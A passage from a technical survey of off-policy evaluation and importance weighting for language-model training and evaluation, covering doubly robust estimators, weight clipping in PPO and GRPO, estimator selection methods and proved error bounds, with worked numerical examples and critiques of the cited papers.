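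Lin and colleagues also trained language models to maximize either the plain weighted estimate or the doubly robust one. On comments that readers had labeled for hate speech, the doubly robust version appeared to do better, though the difference just missed statistical significance. Plain weighting did better on passages about the Hong Kong protests, whose persuasive effect was hard to predict, and the researchers suggest that the outcome model may have added noise there.

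The correction can fail completely when the log is small. If none of ten records contains the third response, the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 0.80. If two of them do, the estimate averages −0.04, which is impossible for a win rate. Clipping the weights at 2 makes the correction less variable but leaves the average estimate at 0.68, so most of the reward model's bias returns.

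### Unknown logging probabilities and paired responses

Developers may have to estimate the logging probabilities, for instance because the responses came from several models or from a commercial service. Suppose they estimate that the logging policy gives the third response 20% of the time when the true figure is 10%. The response's weight becomes 3.5, the correction averages −0.21, and the doubly robust estimate is 0.59. The remaining bias is 0.21, the product of the target policy's probability of the third response (0.7), the proportional error in its weight (½), and the reward model's error (0.6). The estimator is attractive mainly because the product of two small errors is smaller still, but it offers little protection when both errors are large.

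Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, prove a result of this kind for the data that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually produces, in which a person compares two responses from the same logging policy. They estimate the probability that the target policy's response beats the logging policy's. If $Z=1$ when the person prefers $Y_1$ and $Z=0$ when the person prefers $Y_2$, this win rate is

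$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[w(Y_1)\,Z+w(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

The estimator uses each comparison twice to reduce noise, once with $Y_1$ in place of the target policy's response and once with $Y_2$. The doubly robust version subtracts a model's predicted preference from $Z$ and adds the direct estimate. The model doesn't have to assume Bradley-Terry.

Xu and colleagues checked double robustness on a task of writing positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier in place of human raters so that they could compute the true win rate of 0.681. They spoiled the preference model by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the logging probabilities by taking them from a model without the fine-tuning. The error still became small as the data grew when only one of the two was spoiled, but it barely improved beyond 800 comparisons when both were. However, they clipped the weights when they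 used their estimator to train language models, and the proof of double robustness does not cover clipped weights.

### What length does to the weights

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its importance weight is a product too:

$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t,\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

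where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Small differences per token add up to large differences per response.

Suppose that the logarithms of the token ratios are independent with standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$, so the two policies typically differ by about 10% on each token. Over $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the weight has variance $s^2=T\sigma^2$ and is close to normally distributed, which makes the weight itself lognormal. Its average must be 1, so the mean of its logarithm is $-s^2/2$ and its average square is $e^{s^2}$. The effective sample size as a fraction of the log is then

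$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n}\approx e^{-T\sigma^2}.$$

| Tokens per response | Effective sample size, as a share of the log |
|---|---|
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.67% |
| 1,000 | 0.0045% |

For 500-token responses, 10,000 human judgments have an effective sample size of about 67 after reweighting. The median weight is 0.08, and only 13% of responses have a weight above 1, even though the KL divergence between the policies is a moderate 2.5.

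A finite log may contain almost only tiny weights and miss the few enormous ones that would balance them. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, prove that if the weights in a log average at most $a$, the reward model's errors are no larger than $C$, and the direct method is off by at least $b$, then the doubly robust estimate is off by at least $b-Ca$. For example, if the weights average 0.1, the errors are at most 0.6 and the direct method is off by 0.42, the correction can remove at most 0.06 of that error. The estimate looks stable across logs until one happens to contain a rare large weight.

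Checking whether the weights average 1 is therefore a useful test. If the recorded probabilities are exact and the logging policy can produce every response the target policy can, the expected weight is 1 however much the two policies differ. An average that departs from 1 suggests that the sample lacks the rare large weights or that the recorded probabilities are wrong. *Advantage Matching* (2026), which proposes a method of training language models to reason, plots whole-response weights during training and reports such a departure, but attributes it to a mismatch between the policy in training and the one that generated the responses.

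Evaluating a simpler decision can avoid long products. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) treats the choice of tool and conversational style at each turn as the action, instead of the exact words. The researchers estimated the logging probabilities with classifiers and clipped the weights at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. They do not claim an unbiased estimate of a whole conversation's value, since the evaluation treats each turn separately.

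Xiang and colleagues keep the text as the action but drop the probability ratios. They convert each response to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for weights that make the logged responses most closely resemble the target policy's responses. They measure resemblance by optimal transport, the least total distance needed to move the weighted points of one group to match the other. The resulting weights replace the importance weights in the doubly robust correction. They add up to one, so the correction can't vanish merely because all the weights are small.

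The method assumes that the automatic judge makes similar errors on responses with similar embeddings. This assumption may fail when small differences matter, such as when two solutions to a math problem differ in one digit. The researchers tested the method on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4 as the target policy and a weighted combination of small models as the judge. Its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.088 for the doubly robust estimator. The token probabilities were unavailable, so the researchers approximated the importance weights with a classifier. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the errors would have been with exact weights.

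### Token, sequence and cumulative ratios

Training algorithms face the same problem because they often reuse responses from a slightly older version of the policy. They have several ways of making the weights smaller, and *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares four of them. Suppose a response has three tokens with ratios 2, 0.5 and 3.

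| Type of ratio | Calculation for the second token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Whole-sequence | 2 × 0.5 × 3 | 3 |
| Length-normalized | cube root of 3 | 1.44 |
| Cumulative | 2 × 0.5 | 1 |

The token-level ratio leaves out how likely the new policy was to reach that point in the response, so it varies little but is biased. The whole-sequence ratio is the exact importance weight. The length-normalized ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It is stable partly because it hardly reweights the responses. In the 500-token calculation above, its logarithm has a mean of −0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0045, so nearly every response gets a weight within 2% of 1.

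The cumulative ratio is the product of the token ratios up to the current position. Leaving out the later ratios removes noise, and it causes no bias when the quantity to be averaged depends only on the text so far, because the later ratios average 1 whatever came before. If the ratios are independent and each has variance 0.01, the whole-sequence ratio for a 500-token response has about 84 times the variance of the cumulative ratio at token 100.

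Off-policy evaluation can use this saving only if people judge parts of a response as it unfolds. Precup and colleagues used the idea in 2000 for tasks that give rewards along the way. A single judgment of a finished response depends on every token, so an unbiased estimate needs the whole-sequence ratio.

The same restriction affects Zhang and colleagues' own algorithm. Their proof assumes that the training signal at each token depends only on the text up to that point. The version they tested computes every token's signal from the finished response's reward, so the proof doesn't apply to it. On competition mathematics, that version still averaged 58.8% with a 14-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.5% for the length-normalized ratio and 54.6% for the token-level ratio. But the gain seems to come mostly from clipping limits that widen with the token's position. With fixed limits, the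 cumulative ratio averaged 55.7%, about the same as the length-normalized ratio.

### Ranked lists and unordered sets

Bhargava and colleagues' estimators deal with ranked lists. A policy draws $K$ of $L$ candidate responses in order, without repeats, and a person ranks them. As explained earlier, the policy's value is the probability that its first response is also the person's favorite. The direct method fits a Plackett-Luce model to the rankings and calculates this probability for lists from the target policy. The basic importance-weighted estimator is

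$$\hat V_{\text{list}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\pi(A_i\mid x_i)}{\mu(A_i\mid x_i)}\,\mathbf 1\{\text{the first response in }A_i\text{ is the favorite}\},$$

where $A_i$ is the ordered list and the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the person's favorite depends on which responses are in the list but not on the order in which the policy drew them. The evaluator can therefore ignore the logged order. Let $S_i$ be the unordered set of responses, $\nu_\pi(S_i)$ and $\nu_\mu(S_i)$ the probabilities that the two policies draw that set in any order, and $a_i^*$ the favorite. The set-based estimator, which Bhargava and colleagues call SetIPS, is

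$$\hat V_{\text{set}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nu_\pi(S_i\mid x_i)}{\nu_\mu(S_i\mid x_i)}\,\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i).$$

The last factor is the probability that the target policy would put the favorite first, given that it drew this set.

This lowers the variance in two ways. First, the estimator uses the probability of a match instead of checking whether the logged order produced one. Second, the weight of a set is an average of the weights of its orderings, so it varies less. Suppose the two policies in the three-response example draw lists of two. A list of the first and third responses has a weight of 1/3 in that order and 3 in the reverse order, but the set has a weight of 1. Over all lists, the largest weight falls from 21 to 13.6, and the effective sample size rises from 8.5% of the data to 11.1%. If the lists contain all three responses, there is only one set, so every weight is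 1.

Bhargava and colleagues calculate $\pi(a\mid S,x)$ by rescaling the policy's probabilities for single responses so that they add up to one within the set. This is correct only when the set contains every candidate. In the example, when the target policy draws the first and second responses, it ranks the first on top 47% of the time, but rescaling 0.1 and 0.2 gives 33%. Their proof that the estimator is unbiased uses the exact probability, so when the set omits candidates, their formula is biased even if everything else is correct.

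A doubly robust version, SetDR, subtracts a fitted model's prediction from $\pi(a_i^*\mid S_i,x_i)$, weights the difference in the same way and adds the direct estimate. Bhargava and colleagues found the set-based estimators among the more accurate in their simulations. All the weighted versions need the policy's probabilities over the $L$ candidates. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, so Bhargava and colleagues suggest keeping only the most frequent ones. The set-based versions also assume that raters don't favor whichever response they see first.

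### Reweighting the reward model's training data

Importance weights can also go into the reward model itself. Ackermann and colleagues call their method off-policy corrected reward modeling. It fits the reward model to the old comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the new policy would be more likely to produce. With $y_i^+$ for the preferred response and $y_i^-$ for the other, the reward model minimizes

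$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+)-r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big),\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(y_i^+\mid x_i)\,\pi(y_i^-\mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i^+\mid x_i)\,\mu(y_i^-\mid x_i)}.$$

In the three-response example, 4% of the logging policy's pairs consist of the second and third responses. Under the target policy, 28% would, so these pairs get a weight of 7. If the reward model is too simple to fit every response, training then puts more emphasis on getting this comparison right.

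With exact, bounded weights and unlimited data, the method finds the best reward model in its class for the new policy's responses. But each weight now covers two responses, which doubles the variance of its logarithm. In the lognormal calculation, pairs of 500-token responses would reduce the effective sample size to 0.0045% of the number of logged pairs.

Ackermann and colleagues therefore flattened the weights in their language-model experiments by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that is 1,000 times as likely under the new policy gets a weight of about 1.007 instead of 1,000. They compare this to taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, but their weights are flatter than that. Even for a response of 106 tokens, the longest in their chatbot data, the geometric mean is equivalent to a power of about 0.009. They acknowledge that flattening reintroduces bias. With weights this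 close to 1, the theorem about exact weights is of little use for judging the reward models they trained.

The procedure trains the policy with PPO on 100,000 responses, refits the reward model with the new weights, and repeats. After each refit, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. A large reward model, rather than people, labeled the training comparisons and judged the results. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO, 71.4% with one refit, and 73.6% with two, averaged over three runs. When GPT-4.1 nano did the labeling and judging instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4% with two refits.

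Much of the improvement may come from the changed KL penalty. In a separate comparison with one run of each method, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time. Moving the reference point of the penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two. Ordinary PPO also improved with a weaker penalty, but remained below the full method. The experiments don't include a reward model refitted with all weights equal to 1, so they don't show how much the importance weights contribute beyond refitting.

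## Why the settings are chosen by rule of thumb

An off-policy evaluator can't choose settings by testing them against the correct answer, because the target policy's value is unknown. Someone training an image classifier can try ten settings, test each on labeled images kept out of training, and keep the best. Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy (2020) point out in *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* that measuring an estimator's error is itself an off-policy evaluation problem.

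An evaluator can estimate from the log how noisy an estimator is, but not how biased it is. In the three-response example, an evaluator who chose the estimator with the smallest standard error would report the direct method's 0.80, the estimate furthest from the true value of 0.38.

Evaluators and developers still have to make several choices:

- which estimator to use
- where to clip the importance weights
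- how large to make the reward model, and when to stop training it
- how heavily to penalize distance from the starting model (the KL coefficient $\beta$)
- how large to make the networks in fitted Q-evaluation
- how small an effective sample size to accept.

Ordinary validation only partly helps with some of these settings. Developers can check how well a reward model predicts held-out comparisons, but those comparisons usually involve responses from earlier policies. In fitted Q-evaluation, developers can use held-out transitions to measure how well a network predicts its regression targets, but the targets contain the errors of the network fitted for the next step. Choosing $\beta$ requires comparing the values of the policies that different coefficients produce, which is the original evaluation problem. Researchers have proposed cut-offs for data coverage, such as 0.70 for language models.

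Theory sometimes narrows the choice. For clipping, it suggests a limit that grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) uses $\sqrt n$ as the recommended value. With 1,000 records, that limit is about 32 and changes none of the weights in the example. But $\sqrt n/10$ grows at the same rate, and it would cut the weight of 7 to 3.2 and lower the average estimate to 0.26. An evaluator therefore can't choose the limit for a particular log from the growth rate alone.

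### Choosing an estimator from the data

Su and colleagues' method, SLOPE, avoids estimating the bias. It needs a list of estimators that runs from the least biased and noisiest to the most biased and least noisy. Clipping limits in descending order form such a list when rewards are never negative. For each estimate $\hat\theta_i$, let $c_i$ be a bound on its random error that holds with high probability. SLOPE computes the intervals

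$$I_i=[\hat\theta_i-2c_i,\ \hat\theta_i+2c_i]$$

and moves down the list for as long as all the intervals so far share at least one point. It selects the last estimator before this fails. While the intervals overlap, noise could explain the differences between the estimates, so the less noisy estimator looks like the better choice. Once they stop overlapping, at least one estimator probably has a bias larger than its noise bound.

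Su and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selected estimate has an error of at most

$$6\Big(1+\frac1\kappa\Big)\min_i\,(b_i+c_i),$$

where $b_i$ is a bound on the bias of estimator $i$. The number $\kappa$, which is at most 1, limits how quickly the noise bounds may shrink from one estimator to the next. The evaluator doesn't need to know any of the biases, but they must increase down the list.

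The three-response example shows how little this guarantees for a single log. In their experiments, Su and colleagues set $c_i$ to two standard errors. With 1,000 records, the typical interval is then 0.23 to 0.53 without clipping and 0.17 to 0.29 with clipping at 2. The intervals overlap, so SLOPE selects the clipped estimate, which is too low by 0.15. With 4,000 records, the intervals shrink to 0.30 to 0.46 and 0.20 to 0.26. They no longer overlap, so SLOPE correctly rejects clipping. The mistake at 1,000 records is consistent with the theorem, whose multiplier is at least 12. The smallest $b_i+c_i$ is 0.076, so the theorem allows an error of 0.91 in a win rate that must lie between 0 and 1. The theorem is more useful for describing how errors shrink as logs grow.

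Su and colleagues tested SLOPE in simulations. In multi-step tasks, it chose how many steps to reweight before relying on a fitted model for the rest. It was significantly more accurate than MAGIC, an earlier selection method, in 25% of 106 conditions and significantly less accurate in 16%.

SLOPE is harder to use for choosing between different kinds of estimator, because it may be unclear which has more bias. Cief and colleagues found a related problem when using it to choose between importance weighting and the doubly robust estimator. Both are unbiased, so their intervals often overlapped, and SLOPE mostly chose the doubly robust estimator even when that estimator did badly.

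Another approach is to build a practice problem with a known answer. If several policies produced the log, the evaluator can treat one of them as the target and use its average recorded reward as the true value. But the best estimator for that policy may not be the best for the real target. Udagawa, Kiyohara and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation*, therefore try to make the practice problem resemble the real one.

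PAS-IF divides the log into a practice log and a smaller practice target set. A neural network gives each record a probability of going into the target set. Training adjusts these probabilities so that the importance weights between the two parts are close to the real ones and about 20% of the records go into the target set. Each candidate estimator then uses the practice log to predict the average reward in the target set. PAS-IF repeats this on ten resampled copies of the log and selects the estimator with the smallest average squared error.

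The practice problem can resemble the real one only to a limited extent when the real policies differ a lot. In the three-response example, the third response makes up 10% of the log and 70% of the target policy's responses. Even if a practice target set with 20% of the records included every record of the third response, that response would make up only half of the set, and the practice log would contain none. Udagawa and colleagues do not prove that the best estimator on the practice problem is also good on the real one.

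PAS-IF was tested on simulated data and on 40,985 records from an online shop that had used three policies for assigning coupons. With each of the shop's policies in turn as the target, the estimator selected by PAS-IF had a mean squared error that was on average 1.7 to 2.9 times that of the best candidate. The ratio was 2.8 to 4.6 when one of the other logged policies was used as the practice target instead. PAS-IF did better for all three targets, but it ranked the full list of estimators poorly, with average rank correlations of 0.00, 0.34 and 0.12.

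Cief and colleagues argue that ordinary cross-validation can work after all. Its labels are noisy too, and averaging makes up for that. They split the log at random $K$ times, and compute the candidate's estimate $\hat V_k$ from one part and an unbiased estimate $\tilde V_k$ from the other, using importance weighting or the doubly robust estimator. The candidate's score is

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(\hat V_k-\tilde V_k\big)^2.$$

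The noisier of the two estimators gets more records. The method uses ten splits and selects the candidate with the lowest score after adding one standard deviation of its squared differences. This guards against picking a candidate that did well by luck.

Cief and colleagues prove a bound on a candidate's squared error. It contains the expected score, the variances of both estimates, and the squared error of the unbiased estimator on the whole log. More splits make the score more precise but can't reduce that last error, since all the splits reuse the same records. If the log happens to lack a response that the target policy often gives, every split lacks it too. The bound also doesn't show that the selected estimator is close to the best one.

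Researchers tested cross-validation on nine public classification datasets, treating the choice of label as the action and giving a reward of 1 for a correct label. When tuning seven estimators under 90 conditions, it usually did better than SLOPE and PAS-IF. But for estimators with settings derived from theory, those settings generally did best, and cross-validation often only matched them. The researchers also found that if the estimator used on the held-out data is biased, it favors candidates with a similar bias. Using a reward model as the check could therefore favor estimators that share its mistakes.

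Felicioni, Benigni and Ferrari Dacrema (2024) treat estimator selection as a prediction problem in *Automated Off-Policy Estimator Selection via Supervised Learning*. They generated 250,000 artificial evaluation tasks with known answers and measured each estimator's error on them. They trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict this error from 43 features. These include the size of the log, the variance of the rewards and several measures of distance between the two policies. For a new task, the selector, AutoOPE, chooses the estimator with the lowest predicted error.

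They prove in one theorem that the predictions improve with the number of training tasks, provided that new tasks come from the same distribution. A second theorem allows a different distribution but adds a term for the distance between the two distributions, which is unknown for real tasks. Both theorems assume that the features determine each estimator's error, which can't be true in general. If a log never contains the third response, its features are the same whether people like that response or hate it, but the direct method's error differs.

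On logs from a fashion retailer, the estimators chosen by AutoOPE had on average 1.8 times the mean squared error of the best candidate, compared with 5.5 times for those chosen by PAS-IF. AutoOPE also did better than PAS-IF on 37 of 40 tasks made from classification datasets. Felicioni and colleagues did not compare AutoOPE with SLOPE or cross-validation.

None of these four studies used human comparisons or language models. Their tasks mostly had a reward for every record and a short list of actions, whereas a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The earlier log of 10,000 judgments of 500-token responses had an effective sample size of about 67. If cross-validation held out half of that log, the importance-weighted check would have a standard error of about 0.12 for a win rate near one half. That is too noisy to distinguish an estimator with an error of 0.02 from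 one with an error of 0.05, and more random splits of the same log would not remove the noise.

### Clipping during policy training

Training algorithms clip importance ratios too, but for a different purpose. PPO, which Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, usually makes several updates from each batch of responses. For each token, it combines the token-level ratio $r_t$ with an advantage $A_t$, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected. It then maximizes the average of

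$$\min\big(r_tA_t,\ \text{clip}(r_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where the clip function moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end.

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, raising the probability of a good token improves the objective only until the ratio reaches 1.2. Lowering the probability of a bad token helps only until the ratio reaches 0.8. If an update moves a token the wrong way, clipping doesn't stop later updates from moving it back. Each token's contribution to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the model, is

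$$\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}\cdot A_t\cdot r_t\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

The factor $r_t$ is the importance-sampling correction. The factor $\mathbf 1_{\text{active}}$ is 0 once the token has moved past its limit and 1 otherwise.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, clips the same way. It needs no critic because it samples several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

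If the old policy gets a question with a one-token answer right half the time, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. A new policy that is right 80% of the time has ratios of 1.6 and 0.4. The exact reweighted average is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which corresponds to 80% correct. Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2, which corresponds to 60%. The clipped objective therefore badly underestimates the new policy, and it stops increasing once a policy reaches 60%. This is tolerable for training because the algorithm soon draws a new batch from the improved policy.

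Developers therefore choose $\varepsilon$ by whether training stays stable and produces a good model. A poor limit may make reward collapse within a few hundred steps, but developers get no such warning of a biased value estimate. The limits differ widely between algorithms. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, July 2026) used 0.2 in both directions for GRPO, and two variants had different limits: 0.2 downwards and 0.28 upwards for DAPO, and 0.0003 downwards and 0.0004 upwards for GSPO. GSPO's limits are so small because it clips the length-normalized ratio, which stays close to 1. The KL coefficient was 0.001 for GRPO and zero for the other two.

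### Does training need the importance ratio?

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (November 2026), Zhang, Kim and colleagues tested the effects of the correction and clipping separately. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They used each batch for two updates, and the runs lasted 300 steps. Replacing the factor $r_t$ with 1 while keeping the clipping rule had little effect on GRPO's stability but slightly slowed its improvement. Keeping the correction and removing clipping made training unstable.

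The correction was also unnecessary in DAPO, GSPO and Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. But Dr. GRPO also remained stable without clipping. Its final reward was 0.74 with both, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this stability to its smaller updates, so the need for clipping seems to depend on how far each update moves the policy.

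Clipping has no effect if each batch is used for only one update, because every ratio is then exactly 1. GRPO eventually collapsed in this setting, even with a KL penalty of 0.001.

The proposed replacement doesn't need the old policy's probabilities. It ignores any response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. Training remained stable, and an epoch took 2.85 hours instead of 3.37. Average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were about the same as with GRPO, at 26.0 against 25.5 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 34.0 against 33.0 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

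The new threshold of 0.86 is itself a rule of thumb. The paper motivates it with a theorem but doesn't derive the number from it. The theorem shows that a given change in an outcome's probability requires the policy to move furthest in KL divergence when that probability is close to 0 or 1. The researchers tried several thresholds and found that looser ones led to early collapse and tighter ones to lower rewards. The method worked with 16 updates per batch, but they expect it to deteriorate if that number is high enough.

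Li, Li and colleagues drop the correction for some tokens. For each position in a response, they find the largest ratio $M$ of new to old probability among the old policy's most likely tokens. They accept the recorded token with probability $r_t/M$, where $r_t$ is that token's own ratio. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1, and rejected tokens keep $r_t$ as their weight. In rejection sampling, the accepted draws from one distribution follow another, so they conclude that giving accepted tokens a weight of 1 introduces no bias.

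That conclusion is wrong, because the method also keeps the rejected tokens. Suppose that the old policy gives two tokens equal probability and the new policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The first token has a ratio of 1.6, which equals $M$, so the test always accepts it. The second has a ratio of 0.4, so the test accepts it a quarter of the time. Accepted tokens get a weight of 1 and rejected tokens keep their ratio, so the average weights are 1 and 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, instead of 1.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these weights by the old probabilities gives 0.5 and 0.275 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The paper's error bound is similarly flawed, because it implies no error whenever the test accepts every token, even if the exact weight of the whole response is far from 1.

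The method still raised average scores in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.4 percentage points. The comparisons covered three algorithms, mathematics and search tasks, and models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. For GRPO with the 8-billion-parameter model, the average mathematics score rose from 49.05% to 52.59%.

The same experiments give less clear evidence about clipping. GRPO still averaged 48.13% without clipping, and 47.26% with every weight set to 1. Setting every weight to 1 also leaves clipping nothing to act on, so the second run does not isolate the effect of removing the correction. Li, Li and colleagues used a larger model and different tasks from Zhang, Kim and colleagues, and included a small KL penalty for GRPO. Any of these differences might explain why training without clipping did not collapse. Li, Li and colleagues also report no margins of error for these scores, so differences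 of one or two points are weak evidence.

These results support the use of heuristics in practice, because a biased estimate can guide training well even if it measures a policy's value poorly. Training needs updates that improve the policy, and the next batch can correct mistakes. Zhang, Kim and colleagues describe their claim as "empirical rather than statistical", since clipping already makes the estimate biased. Developers can judge the finished model by its performance.

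The defence is weaker for off-policy evaluation, where the estimate is the final product and there may be no new responses to correct it. The defence also depends on rewards that reflect what developers want. Both 2026 studies used automatic checks of whether answers were right. A learned reward model can make errors that such checks do not, and a clipping rule that keeps training stable does not correct those errors.

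## Error bounds and confidence intervals that have been proved

A theorem can bound the error of an estimate even when an evaluator has no new judgments to check it against. In 2024, Li and colleagues published what they believed to be the first such theorem for rewards learned from comparisons. It covers fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a multi-step policy's value by regression, working backwards from the last step. Later work deals mostly with single-step problems, such as a language model answering a prompt, and some of it gives confidence intervals that an evaluator can compute.

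### A bound for policies that act many times

Li and colleagues assume that every reward lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

$$\mathbb E\,|\hat v^\pi-v^\pi|\;\lesssim\; H\kappa_1\Big(K^{-\frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+d}}+\sqrt{D/K}\Big)+H(\kappa_1+\kappa_2)\,K_{\text{HF}}^{-\frac{\tilde\alpha}{2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d}}.$$

The left side is the size of the error, averaged over all the datasets that the same process might have produced. The quantities on the right are:

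- $H$, the number of steps in the task
- $K$ and $K_{\text{HF}}$, the numbers of recorded transitions and human choices for each step
- $D$, the number of coordinates that describe a situation and action, and $d$, the number that would be enough (a picture of a robot arm may have 4,096 pixels, although a few joint angles determine them all)
- $\alpha$, the smoothness of the expected future value, which is roughly the number of times one can differentiate it
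- $\tilde\alpha$ and $\tilde d$, the smoothness of the reward and the number of features it depends on
- $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$, which measure how far the target policy's behavior differs from the transitions and from the human comparisons.

To define the last two, take distributions $q_1$ and $q_2$ and a class of functions $\mathcal Q$, and let

$$1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_1,q_2)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal Q}\frac{\big(\mathbb E_{q_1}[f]\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{q_2}[f^2]}.$$

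Write $q_h^\pi$ for the situations and actions that the target policy meets at step $h$, $q_h^{\pi_0}$ for those of the logging policy, and $\eta_h$ for those shown to people. Then

$$\kappa_1=\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_h^\pi,q_h^{\pi_0})},\qquad \kappa_2=\sum_{h=1}^H\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_h^\pi,\eta_h)}.$$

If $\mathcal Q$ contains every function, the ratio equals the average squared importance weight. In the earlier three-response example, this average is 5.11, which also determines the effective sample size. A smaller class gives a smaller ratio. If every function in $\mathcal Q$ gave the second and third responses the same value, the ratio would fall to 2.71, but such a class couldn't represent their true win rates of 0.6 and 0.3.

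### How fast the bound shrinks

With smoothness 2 and dimension 10, the leading term shrinks as $K^{-1/7}$, so halving it takes $2^7=128$ times as many transitions. Halving the error of an ordinary average takes only four times as much data. The reward term shrinks even more slowly for the same smoothness and dimension.

| Dimension (smoothness 2) | Transitions needed to halve the leading term | Comparisons needed to halve the reward term |
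|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 times as many | 16 times as many |
| 10 | 128 times as many | 4,096 times as many |
| 20 | 4,096 times as many | 4.2 million times as many |

The conference paper is inconsistent about the exponent in the reward term. The theorem has $\tilde\alpha/(2\tilde\alpha+2\tilde d)$, which also follows from the paper's separate result on reward learning, but the last line of Li and colleagues' proof has $\tilde d/(2\tilde\alpha+\tilde d)$. The latter must be a misprint, because it would make learning faster as the dimension rises. The network sizes in the theorem don't match its exponent either. With $\tilde\alpha=\tilde d=2$ and 10,000 comparisons, the theorem's formula gives a reward network width proportional to 22, whereas the reward-learning result requires 100.

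Li and colleagues argue that people need to make few comparisons when the reward is simpler than the rest of the task. Suppose the task and the reward both have smoothness 2, but the task has dimension 10 and the reward depends on only two features. The reward term then matches the leading term when $K_{\text{HF}}=K^{4/7}$, which is about 2,700 comparisons for a million transitions, ignoring constants. If the reward depends on ten features, the same calculation gives 19 billion comparisons.

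The theorem shows that if human rewards depend on few features, that would explain why small sets of comparisons have worked for language models. The paper proposes this explanation, but its evidence that human rewards depend on few features is that small sets of comparisons have worked. Whether human preferences are simple in this sense remains open.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with rewards fitted to people's choices by maximum likelihood. A standard argument bounds the error in the choice probabilities these rewards predict. The log-odds that a person picks an option over the one with zero reward equal that option's reward, so the error in the rewards can be bounded too.

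A small error in a probability can cause a large error in its logarithm if the probability is close to zero. If rewards are between 0 and 1, no choice probability gets that small, because a person picks each of the three options at least 15% of the time. But this range also implies that nobody prefers one option to another more than 73% of the time. If some preferences are as strong as 99%, the smallest choice probability can drop to 0.5%, and the constant omitted from the bound grows accordingly.

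The next step carries the error from the data to the target policy. By the definition of $\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}$, any function $g$ in the class satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{q_1}[g]\le\sqrt{1+\chi^2_{\mathcal Q}(q_1,q_2)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{q_2}[g^2]}.$$

In the three-response example, the reward model is off by 0.6 on a response that makes up 10% of the log, so its root-mean-square error on the log is 0.19. Multiplying this by $\sqrt{5.11}$ gives an upper bound of 0.43 on its average error under the target policy. The actual error is 0.42, so the bound is nearly tight here.

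Li and colleagues apply this at every step, working backwards. The error at one step is at most the error at the following step plus the new regression and reward errors. The mismatch factors therefore add up over the steps instead of multiplying, which is why $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are sums.

The regression error depends on the size of the network. Approximating the value to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ parameters, and each parameter adds roughly $1/K$ to the squared error. Setting the squared approximation error equal to the total error from the parameters, $\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}/K$, gives $\varepsilon=K^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$.

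The detailed proof has a gap. The regression has to fit the learned reward on the logging policy's transitions, but for this step Li and colleagues use a bound they proved only for the pairs shown to people. This works if the two datasets cover similar situations, but the theorem doesn't list that condition. Using the regression only for future value and adding the learned reward afterwards would probably avoid the problem.

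### Using the bound in practice

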